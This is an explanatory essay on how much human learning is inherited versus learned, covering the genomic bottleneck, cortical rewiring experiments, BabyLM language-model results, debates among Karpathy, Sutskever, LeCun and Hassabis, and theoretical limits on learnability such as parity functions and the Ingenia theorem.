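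## How much of human learning is inherited, and how general it is

Evolution produced children who learn quickly, whatever part luck played. What engineers can conclude from this depends on what a child's brain contains at birth. If evolution supplied little more than a general learning rule, then children show that such a rule exists and needs only a few years of experience to work. If evolution also supplied much of the knowledge, children show only that a well-prepared learner can learn quickly, and engineers would have to prepare their systems too.

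### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculates how much space a complete list of the brain's connections would need. Identifying one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits, because 2<sup>37</sup> is slightly more than 10<sup>11</sup>. Listing the targets of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, without their strengths, would therefore take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460 terabytes, which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

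The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list all the connections between its neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the genome can hold about 200 million bits, while a table of the connections among the worm's 302 neurons needs only about 90,000. A mammal's genome is too small to list its brain's connections. Zador calls this limit on what parents can pass to their offspring the "genomic bottleneck". The genome has to contain rules that produce the wiring as the brain grows. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is very short and can wire a grid of any size.

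People draw opposite conclusions from the genome's limited capacity. Some reason that the genome can't contain much knowledge, so it must contain a fairly simple learning rule, and the rest must be learned from experience. Zador thinks the bottleneck compresses inherited abilities without removing them. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and colts walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, so a genome of that size has room for at least some complicated behaviour.

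The genome's 750 megabytes is tiny for a list of synapses but large for a program, so its size doesn't settle which of these views is right. One version of GPT-BERT, a small language model described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), has about 31 million weights. At one byte each, they would fill 4% of the genome. But most human DNA probably has no function, and the rest is needed to build the whole body, so the brain's share may be only tens of megabytes. That could still hold a lot of knowledge, a complicated learning rule, or some of each.

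Zador also argues that natural selection favours innate skill. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and another starts at 50% and takes a month to reach 98%, more of the first will survive to breed. But he accepts that learning is an advantage when an animal's surroundings change within its lifetime, or when it leads to better adult performance. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees but has to learn where the local ones are. He calls people an outlier, since we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. Human infants are helpless for a long time, which is some evidence that we evolved to rely more on learning than spiders did.

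### Growing a network from a smaller one

The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, so human genomes could presumably have been larger. Zador suspects that a small one is an advantage, because it forces evolution to find wiring rules that generalise. Shuvaev and colleagues, who include him, tested this idea with artificial networks. A large network performs a task, and a much smaller network stands in for the genome. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the whole large network. The researchers repeated three steps:

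1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. Rebuild the large network from the small one and start again.

For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973. After 500 rounds, a newly built large network recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for a network with random weights and 98% for a fully trained one. The large network still started at 79% when the small one had only 613 numbers. For the video game BeamRider, the researchers compressed the network about 3,500-fold with hardly any loss of skill.

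A short description can therefore contain a skill. The experiments give much less support to the idea that compression produces a better learner. A network built this way started at 76% accuracy on photographs of ten kinds of object, but then improved no faster than an ordinary network trained to the same level. A network built to recognise digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights.

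Some results were more encouraging. A network built for the object photographs learned a set of house numbers in about one pass, while a network with random weights needed about 20. Copying the original, uncompressed weights worked equally well but meant transferring 92 times as many numbers. A simulated cheetah adapted faster to stronger gravity if its network had come through the bottleneck, because compression had removed odd ways of moving, such as sliding on its chin, that stopped working when gravity changed.

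In these experiments, the small network learned directly from the trained weights of the large one. Evolution can't do this, because an animal's DNA doesn't record what its brain has learned. Compression by a factor of a few thousand is also far short of 600,000. A better test would select small networks for how quickly the large ones learn unfamiliar tasks, instead of how well they perform at first. If the selected networks contained little except a learning rule, that would support the view that a small genome implies a simple learner.

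### One cortex for many tasks

The strongest evidence for a general learning rule comes from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. In the 1950s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that cells stacked in a narrow vertical column of cortex respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that the whole cortex consists of such columns and performs the same basic operation everywhere. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision mainly because its input comes from the eyes.

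Mriganka Sur and his colleagues redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex in ferrets, which are born before the nerves from their eyes have finished connecting to the brain. In newborn ferrets, they removed some of the normal targets of these nerves and cut off the input from the ears to the part of the brain that feeds the auditory cortex. Nerves from the eyes then grew into that part. Many cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and cells that responded to similar angles lay near one another.

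The ferrets could also use these signals. In a study published in 2000, the team rewired only one side of the brain and taught the animals to go to one spout when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. The ferrets learned the task with the normal side. When a light then appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, they usually went to the spout for lights. Something similar happens in people without surgery. When people who have been blind from an early age read Braille, their visual cortex is active, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses causes reading errors.

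These findings would be very surprising if each area of cortex came with its own specialised program. But the rewired cortex had a less orderly map of angles than normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less sharply with it. Zador agrees that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring, but notes that each has its peculiarities. Areas also differ in neuron density and in the number of synapses per neuron, and genes mark out many of their borders before any signals arrive from the senses.

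A circuit common across the cortex needn't be simple. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine it, and engineers could find that its learning rule depends on many interacting details. Detailed maps of several areas, with recordings from the same tissue, would help settle how uniform the cortex is. If one model with one learning rule could predict how each area develops when only its inputs change, Mountcastle would be essentially right.

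### A larger primate brain

If some new mechanism makes people much better learners than other apes, engineers would have to discover it. Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work suggests there may be no such mechanism. She and her colleagues dissolved brain tissue into a uniform soup and counted the cell nuclei in samples. They found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. In 2009, she described the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain.

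Primate brains can add neurons with less extra weight than rodent brains can. Larger rodent brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, neurons stay about the same size, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only about ten times as much. This lets the human cortex hold about 16 billion neurons. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, and the elephant's cortex has fewer than 6 billion.

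Zador likewise finds no evidence that human brains use any basic principle that mouse brains lack, and he thinks the step from mouse to human intelligence may be small compared with the step to mouse intelligence. If so, there was probably no hard evolutionary step between apes and people. But cell counts don't show how the cells connect or what they do. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a person, and nobody has shown that it learns as much as people do. The whale might learn as much if it had hands and language, or a small change in wiring may have made human learning different.

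### What newborns bring with them

Carolyn Goren and her colleagues reported in 1975 that babies with a median age of nine minutes turned further to follow a moving pattern that looked like a face than one with the same features scrambled. Other researchers later replicated the finding. *Complex computation from developmental priors* cites evidence that human fetuses respond to face-like shapes. In another experiment, babies a few days old heard sequences of either 4 or 12 syllables and looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects.

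These preferences are innate, but they may involve little knowledge. Three dark patches in a triangle are enough to attract a newborn, and a rule for detecting them could be very short. Mark Johnson and John Morton, who repeated the face experiment, proposed that a crude detector outside the cortex makes babies look at faces, and that the cortex then learns about faces from what the babies see.

Experiments on monkeys raised without seeing faces have produced conflicting results. Zador cites work in which such monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw any. But in 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues reported that monkeys raised this way didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces, and that they looked at hands more than at faces. People blind from birth, however, have a region that responds when they feel models of faces, in roughly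 the same place as the region that responds when sighted people see faces. Seeing faces seems necessary for the monkeys' patches to develop, while something in the inherited wiring influences where such regions form.

Rats have a similar mixture of innate and learned structure. Some cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire when the rat is in a particular place. Zador notes that these cells form a map of space when young rats first explore outside the nest, though the map's contents depend on the place. He thinks language may be similar, with inherited circuits that let children pick up the words and grammar of whatever language they hear.

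The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that its initial contents are no use to the animal until it has had some experience. Most of the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate reflexes and drives. In his view, the genome can specify a sophisticated learning rule and overall layout, but no knowledge in the cortex. Johnson and Morton's account fits this view well.

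Animals are easier to study than babies because researchers can control everything the animals see. Justin Wood and his colleagues raised newly hatched chicks in enclosures where the only object they saw was a virtual one, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. The chicks could later recognise it from new angles. In 2023, his group trained artificial networks on simulated views from inside the same enclosures, and the networks passed the same test. For this one skill, a network without a chick's inherited brain needed no more visual experience than a chick. Applying the same method to a wide range of skills would show which ones need inherited knowledge and which need only enough suitable experience.

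### Words heard and words read

Children probably hear fewer than 100 million words before adolescence. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million, they process grammar much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). Large language models train on trillions of words. Ten trillion is 200,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard.

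This ratio exaggerates how much worse the models are at learning, because they also learn more facts than any person knows, in dozens of languages. It also leaves out everything children learn from sources other than words. The neural network researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that the eyes send the brain about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes in the first four years of life, somewhat more data than in 10 trillion words. But much of this data is repetitive. Children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason without it, so vision may help but isn't necessary for learning from so few words.

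A fairer comparison gives a model only as much language as a child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, does this with two main tracks, limited to 10 million and 100 million words. A common test of the results is BLiMP, which consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences, such as "the keys to the shed are lost" and "the keys to the shed is lost". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Bazin and colleagues compare the scores of several models with those of adults:

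| Learner | Words in the training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 0.73 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 0.75 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 0.86 |
| An individual adult | | about 0.9 |
| Twenty adults combined | | 0.96 |

GPT-BERT learns by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. It comes close to an individual adult's performance, although it has no built-in knowledge of grammar. Charpentier and colleagues report that some BabyLM entries score about as well on BLiMP as a model with 70 billion weights.

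The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists cite as evidence for innate grammar. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Children learn this, although they rarely hear such sentences. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on up to 100 million words hardly do better than chance at forming questions, and that increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words doesn't help. Training on speech to children instead of Wikipedia also makes little consistent difference, which suggests that the models use their data differently than children do.

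Wilcox (2025) and the competition's other organisers see the results more favourably, concluding that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in ways that are plausible for people. Bazin and colleagues reply that the models fail on exactly the cases in dispute, so the results don't refute the argument for innate grammar. They add that these failures don't prove innate grammar necessary either. Both judgements fit the table, because the models learn most of English grammar without built-in rules but have so far failed to learn a small, important part of it.

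The competition's rules favour the models in one respect, because a model can reread its training text, whereas a child hears each sentence once. GPT-BERT won in 2024, when there was no limit on rereading. In 2025 the rules limited models to ten readings, and GPT-BERT served as a baseline. No entry in the 100-million-word track matched its best overall average that year, but in the 10-million-word track two new models averaged 42.3, against 37.4 for the best GPT-BERT baseline.

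Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, added a multilingual track that covers English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the leaderboard's best score on a BLiMP test in any of these languages was 80.75%, for English in the 100-million-word track. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes the model that led the multilingual track when its developers submitted it. They used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text. The final model learned from relatively few words, but the model that prepared them had been trained on vastly more, so the final model is poor evidence about what a learner can do with a child's experience alone.

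The weakest results are on knowledge of the world. The BabyLM competition also uses a test called EWoK, in which models choose between two statements about everyday situations. Guessing would score 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.54%, the highest in the 100-million-word track at the time. Low scores are not surprising, since a model trained only on text gets no visual data about how things fall or break.

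The most important failure for human-level learning is in picking up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which large models can do without any change to their weights. The organisers tried to test BabyLM models this way but gave up because the ability doesn't emerge robustly from so little data. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that a mechanism the ability depends on develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Models trained on a child's amount of text can therefore learn much of a language, but they don't become quick learners as children do. A model that did both on 50 million words, with no help from a larger model, would show that learning a language, at least, needs no inherited knowledge.

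### Whether pretraining is more like evolution or childhood

Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, is extremely inefficient if it corresponds to childhood. If it corresponds to evolution, the trillions of words the model trains on replace what a child inherits, and the fair comparison is between what a child learns and what a model learns after pretraining. Zador similarly suggested in 2019 that training an artificial network covers the work of both evolution and individual learning, so it could as well be called "supervised evolution".

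Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, took this side in an October 2025 essay that MarketNews reposted, writing that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution". He argues that a network with billions of weights needs a good starting point before it can learn from rewards. Text from the internet can provide that starting point, which nobody is going to produce by rerunning evolution.

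The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged the comparison in an interview that month, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Patel argued that evolution had to fit everything into 3 gigabytes of DNA (750 megabytes, at 2 bits per base pair), so it must have found a way to learn within a lifetime instead of storing knowledge. Karpathy agreed that DNA contains remarkably compressed learning algorithms, but said he wanted to build useful things, not animals. He calls language models "ghosts" because they come from "imitation of humans" (quoted by Willison), not from evolution.

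Patel's objection is a good one, because a large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more and store an enormous number of facts, which makes them more like an educated adult's memory than a genome. But pretraining also produces the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is more like what a child is born with. Karpathy said in the interview that he would like to keep the ability to think and learn while removing much of the memorised knowledge.

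Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI company, doubts that inheritance explains the human advantage. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview Patel published in November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argued that evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but that people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for specifically. This suggests that people have a better way of learning than models do.

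The argument is strong against the idea that we inherit separate knowledge for each skill, but weaker against the idea that we inherit abilities mathematics can reuse, such as a sense of space and number. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages to suit human minds. Sutskever's example, reported in The Decoder, of a teenager who learns to drive in about 10 hours has a similar weakness, because the teenager has already spent 16 years learning how objects move.

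Sutskever suspects that evolution contributed something to learning itself. He suggests that emotions help people judge how well they are doing long before they see a final result, and that evolution determined how this works. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who also spoke to Patel in late 2025, gives such signals the main role. He argued that AI researchers have concentrated on network designs and learning rules, while much of what evolution developed may be detailed reward signals that determine what the cortex learns and when. His argument builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into a large part that learns and a small part that steers it. If they are right, a small genome can still make learning very efficient, but engineers would have to work out what the signals are.

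Engineers could test whether pretraining can produce an equivalent of humans' inherited ability to learn. They would compress a pretrained model to fewer than 750 megabytes, remove its knowledge of a language, and teach it that language from 50 million words. If the model learned the language as well as a child does, pretraining would have produced such an equivalent. If it needed billions of words, Patel would be right that pretraining and evolution produce different things.

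### How general people are

Children might learn quickly only because the world contains the kinds of things their brains expect. Some researchers go further and deny that people are general learners. In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people think of themselves as general because they overlook problems they can't handle. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports his example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember and search enough possible moves.

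Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns, but said that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

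LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about words, and offered a calculation. If each of the million fibres in an optic nerve is either on or off, there are about 10<sup>301,030</sup> possible patterns, and the number of rules that sort them into two groups is 2 raised to that power. If 32 bits are enough to describe each of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, a brain can implement at most 2<sup>3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup> rules, a vanishingly small share of the total.

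The calculation is correct, but it applies to every computer anyone could build. Nearly all those rules are random tables with no pattern to learn, so failing to learn them is not a defect. The calculation shows that people are not universal learners, which Hassabis had already granted. His appeal to Turing machines is equally weak evidence that human learning is general, because a system that can carry out any computation may still learn very badly.

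The two men might still disagree about problems that do have a learnable pattern. George, who thinks human intelligence is general within limits, suggests finding out which limits come from the brain's hardware and which come from its way of learning. People's weakness at chess looks like a hardware limit, since a person with unlimited time and paper could search as many moves as a computer. Their difficulty with scrambled pictures comes from the way they learn. If someone rearranges the pixels of every handwritten digit in the same random way, a simple network that treats all pixels alike learns to recognise the digits as easily as before. A person would find this extremely hard, because human vision relies on neighbouring points belonging together.

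So people are less general than a simple network in one respect, but the same assumption probably helps them learn from fewer pictures when it holds. Zador concludes that "general" intelligence is a particular set of human abilities, and that only a machine built much like a brain could match it. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong, since a different design might have biases that suit the same world.

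Researchers could measure how general human learning is by giving people and machines many unfamiliar tasks, each with a pattern that some practical method can learn, and counting how many examples each learner needs. If people learned quickly only when a task resembled something in ordinary life, LeCun's description would be better. If they also learned quickly when the rules were unlike any in ordinary life, Hassabis would have evidence for a general learner without relying on what is possible with infinite memory.

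## Whether what a network can represent can also be learned

LeCun and Hassabis agree that no learner can do well on every possible task. David Wolpert proved a precise version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. Suppose three switches control a lamp in some unknown way, and a learner has seen five of the eight settings. The lamp could be on or off in each of the other three, so there are eight ways to complete the pattern. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets all three settings right in one completion, two right in three, one right in three, and none right in one. Its average across the eight completions is 1.5 out of 3, the same as guessing. A learner that always predicted the opposite of what the first five settings suggested would do equally well.

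The average counts all eight completions equally, which assumes that the settings already seen give no information about the rest. A learner with some prior information about the lamp can do better. Suppose only some of the switches are connected, and the lamp is on exactly when an odd number of the connected ones are up. Eight rules have this form (one for each set of connected switches, including none), and seeing the lamp at any five settings rules out all but one of them. A learner restricted to these rules therefore always predicts the other three settings correctly.

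Some simple methods eventually learn any rule without such knowledge. A nearest-neighbour method stores its examples and classifies a new case by the most common class among its neighbours, the stored examples most similar to it. In 1977, Charles Stone proved that if the number of neighbours grows with the number of examples, but more slowly (say, 10 for 100 examples and 100 for 10,000), the method's error rate approaches the lowest that any method could achieve. This holds whatever the rule and however the cases are distributed, a property statisticians call universal consistency.

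Stone's theorem doesn't bound the number of examples this takes, and Luc Devroye showed in 1982 that no bound could hold for every distribution. For any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a distribution on which the method improves more slowly. So a method guaranteed to succeed in the limit may still need more examples than anyone could collect. Solomonoff's predictor does have a definite bound on its total error, but no computer can run it.

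### A lamp with thirty switches

A larger version of the lamp example shows the difference between what a network can represent and what it can learn. Suppose the lamp has 30 switches and 15 of them are connected, but we don't know which. As before, the lamp is on when an odd number of connected switches are up. Computer scientists call this kind of rule a parity function.

A small network with 15 hidden units can represent whether the number of connected switches that are up is odd or even. The first hidden unit responds when at least one connected switch is up, the second when at least two are up, and so on. If the output weights alternate between +1 and −1, the total is 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even number. The stairwell lamp with two switches is the simplest case.

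The rule is also easy to learn by algebra. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the first switch is connected and 0 if not, and likewise for the others. Each example then gives an equation in which only odd and even matter. With three switches, if the lamp is on when the first two are up, off when the last two are up, and on when all three are up, then

*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> is odd, *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> is even, and *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> is odd.

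Comparing the first and last equations shows that *s*<sub>3</sub> is 0. So *s*<sub>2</sub> is 0 as well, and only the first switch is connected. With 30 switches, 40 random examples determine the answer more than 99.9% of the time, and a computer can solve the equations instantly.

A nearest-neighbour method does very badly. The training example most similar to a new setting usually differs from it in a single switch, and if that switch is connected, the method's answer is wrong. The method needs examples of most of the roughly one billion settings before it becomes reliable.

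Gradient descent also fails if the network's initial weights are unrelated to the hidden wiring. Each step depends on an average over many examples, and the wiring affects that average only through the correlation between the lamp and a function of the switches determined by the current network. Two lamps with different wiring agree in exactly half of all settings, so their rules are uncorrelated. As a result, no function can correlate strongly with more than a few of the billion possible rules, and the typical correlation is at most about 1 in 33,000. Detecting a signal that weak takes about a billion examples, so gradient descent does no better than trying every possible wiring. With 100 switches, the correlation is around 10<sup>−15</sup>, which ordinary rounding errors would hide. For a similar reason, parity functions are not evolvable in Valiant's model.

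This failure doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. The Alignment Forum post *the subset parity learning problem* describes the problem as a game in which one player hides a subset of switches and the other chooses how to train a network without knowing the subset. The chance that the network reaches even 51% accuracy is exponentially small in the number of switches.

But the difficulty depends on how many switches are connected and on the distribution of examples. If three of the 30 switches are connected, there are only 4,060 possible sets of connected switches, and ordinary networks can learn the rule. Suppose instead that 15 are connected, but each of the 30 switches is up only one time in 30. The lamp is then on 69% of the time when a given connected switch is up, but only 32% of the time when a given unconnected one is up. This difference gives gradient descent a strong signal to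 follow.

*The Power of Random Features* (2025) generalises this contrast. If gradient descent has to work for every distribution of inputs, on average it can do no more than learn weights for a fixed set of random features, as if the hidden units never changed. That is not enough to learn parity, but gradient descent designed for a particular distribution can learn random parity functions.

Algebra, however, needs examples without errors. If one lamp reading in ten is wrong, 30 equations are all correct only 4% of the time, which is still manageable because one can try different sets of 30. With 300 switches, the chance that all 300 equations are correct is about 2 in 100 trillion. Cryptographers have designed ciphers that rely on the difficulty of this problem.

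People can't see the wiring in a list of 40 settings either, but someone who knows algebra can work it out on paper. A machine with human-level learning would need to do the same, which is a much weaker requirement than learning parity by adjusting weights. The example shows that gradient descent can miss a simple rule, but not that the rules people learn are like this one.

### Fitting a network of fixed size

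Training can be hard even when the network is tiny. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with any number of inputs but only two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit responds when a weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any weights fit a whole list of inputs and correct outputs is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete ones are the hardest in the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

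Blum and Rivest used an argument called a reduction, in which they translated another problem into training data. The problem is to decide, given a list of committees, whether all the members can be divided into two camps so that every committee has someone from each. They showed how to turn any such list into examples that the three-unit network can fit if and only if such a division exists. A fast training method would therefore solve the committee problem quickly, and computer scientists already knew that problem was NP-complete.

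The proof applies to the hardest possible lists of examples and to a network that can't grow. Engineers rarely face either condition. They usually train networks with far more units than the task requires, which tends to make training easier because many different combinations of weights fit the data.

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that for some problems, including some related to image reconstruction, an accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute it, even with unlimited running time. In one family of cases, no algorithm can reliably achieve three correct digits. Achieving two requires an unlimited supply of training data, while a limited supply is enough for one.

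The trouble comes from data with limited precision. Suppose an algorithm has to choose *u* and *v* so that *au* + *v* = 1 and |*u*| + |*v*| is as small as possible. If *a* is slightly more than 1, the answer is *u* = 1/*a* and *v* = 0. If *a* is slightly less than 1, it is *u* = 0 and *v* = 1. The algorithm can use ever more precise measurements of *a*, but it has to answer at some point. If every measurement so far is close to 1, the true value may still be on either side of 1. This limits what training can achieve, but it is unlikely to affect human-level learning much, because brains also work with noisy measurements and people seldom need to make decisions that depend on arbitrarily small differences.

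### When training succeeds

Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent can learn whatever any polynomial-time method can learn, including parity, if it processes examples one at a time and starts from a suitable network. The network's initial weights set it up to carry out the other method, and each update stores information about the latest example. For the lamp, the network can store the examples and solve the equations. The weak-signal argument doesn't apply, because it concerns averages over many examples.

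Abbe and Sandon's result shows that training by gradient descent does not fundamentally limit what machines can learn. But someone has to know the other method to build the initial network. The result gives engineers no way to find the right starting point, and random weights will not work.

Eran Malach showed in 2023 that better training data can replace much of this preparation. He considered very simple models that predict the next token from a weighted sum of features of the text so far. If their training text includes suitable intermediate steps, they can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently. For the 30 switches, the text could list the connected ones in order, noting after each whether the count so far is odd or even. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one switch, so the model has to learn a series of small problems instead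 of one with no usable signal. Malach measures how hard a function is to learn this way by how many intermediate tokens are needed.

Later work used more realistic models or gave them less help. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2025 that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if training supplies the correct intermediate results. It can also learn parity efficiently while generating its own steps, if it has extra data to check them. Nirmit Joshi and colleagues showed the same year that when one fixed rule produces every step, the number of examples needed need not grow with the number of steps.

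In these results, the model still needs intermediate steps to learn from or check against. Nikolaos Tsilivis, Malach and two colleagues studied training text that rarely includes such steps. A model trained on this text mostly guesses, but occasionally writes out the steps and gets the right answer. They showed that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, can then make the model write out the steps more often. Suppose 1% of the model's answers include correct working and the rest are guesses, half of them wrong. Each round of keeping only the correct answers roughly doubles the odds that an answer includes working, so after seven rounds most answers include it.

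Human learners also get intermediate steps. Teachers explain their reasoning, textbooks contain worked examples, and much of what people write shows how they reached a conclusion. But nobody shows a child the steps by which a brain recognises a face or decides what a sentence means. The positive results are therefore more relevant to skills that people can explain than to abilities that children acquire before they can follow an explanation.

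### Rules that no method can learn quickly

If a target is too hard for every training method, switching methods won't help. In 1984 Valiant gave the standard definition of learning from examples, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if a polynomial-time method can, with high probability, closely approximate any rule in the class from random examples, whatever distribution the examples come from.

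Valiant also saw that cryptography provides rules that aren't learnable in this sense. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that this follows from the definition of a pseudorandom function, a rule that is easy to compute but whose outputs no fast method can tell from random ones. A fast method that learned to predict the outputs could tell them from random ones, so no fast method can learn the rule, even with unlimited examples.

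However, nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. Xiao (2009) explains that if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then PAC learning is hard. If PAC learning is hard, then P ≠ NP, so an unconditional proof that learning is hard would also settle a famous open problem in mathematics. For now, every proof that learning is hard has to start from an unproved assumption, although most experts accept the usual ones.

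Most learning theorists therefore think that some easily computed rules cannot be learned in practice. That leaves open whether the rules behind human behaviour are among them.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the best-known objections to language models by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unrepresentable or unlearnable. Many of them are about learning. For example, LeCun has argued that language models lack a model of the world. The approximation theorem suggests that a large enough network could represent one, so the remaining question is whether a network can learn it from text.

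Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They grant that human thought is a form of computation and that it takes only polynomial time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample as many perfect records of human behaviour as she likes and use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

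Each record pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Situations are strings of *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction is the chance that a random behaviour is appropriate. The extra term ε(*n*) only has to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed *d* once *n* is large enough. If 4 out of every 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, *n* is 100 and *d* is 2, a program that gets 0.41% of situations right would be good enough. Ingenia doesn't need to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is also non-negligible.

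Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They prove it intractable by a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. There, someone receives samples that pair *n*-bit strings with single bits, along with a number *k* and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts the bit perfectly.
- No program of length at most *k* predicts it with probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−δ</sup></sup>, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

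If *n* is 10,000 and δ is 1/2, the extra term is 1/2<sup>100</sup>, so the promise rules out everything between perfection and what is practically guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is intractable, even though it seems as if it should be easy.

Suppose Ingenia did have a fast method. Anyone could then use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the samples to the method as if the strings were situations and the bits were behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
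2. Run the method many times, and test each resulting program on fresh samples.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, conclude that no program of the permitted length works.

This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be "decoys" that behave quite unlike people in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look in casual tests. They add that building one ability at a time wouldn't help, because if engineers could also combine the parts quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

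### Guerzhoy's reply

The reduction gives Ingenia's method whatever samples the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, and these need not resemble human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this as the central flaw. A method might work well on records of human behaviour but fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The proof in the paper's appendix requires a method that works on any distribution. It shows that no fast method learns every easily computed rule, which theorists had believed since Valiant's work in 1984.

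Guerzhoy points out that the argument would also rule out learning that is known to be possible. The same argument applies if "human behaviour" is replaced by "the correct labels for ImageNet pictures", yet networks have learned to classify those pictures. It would even rule out the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

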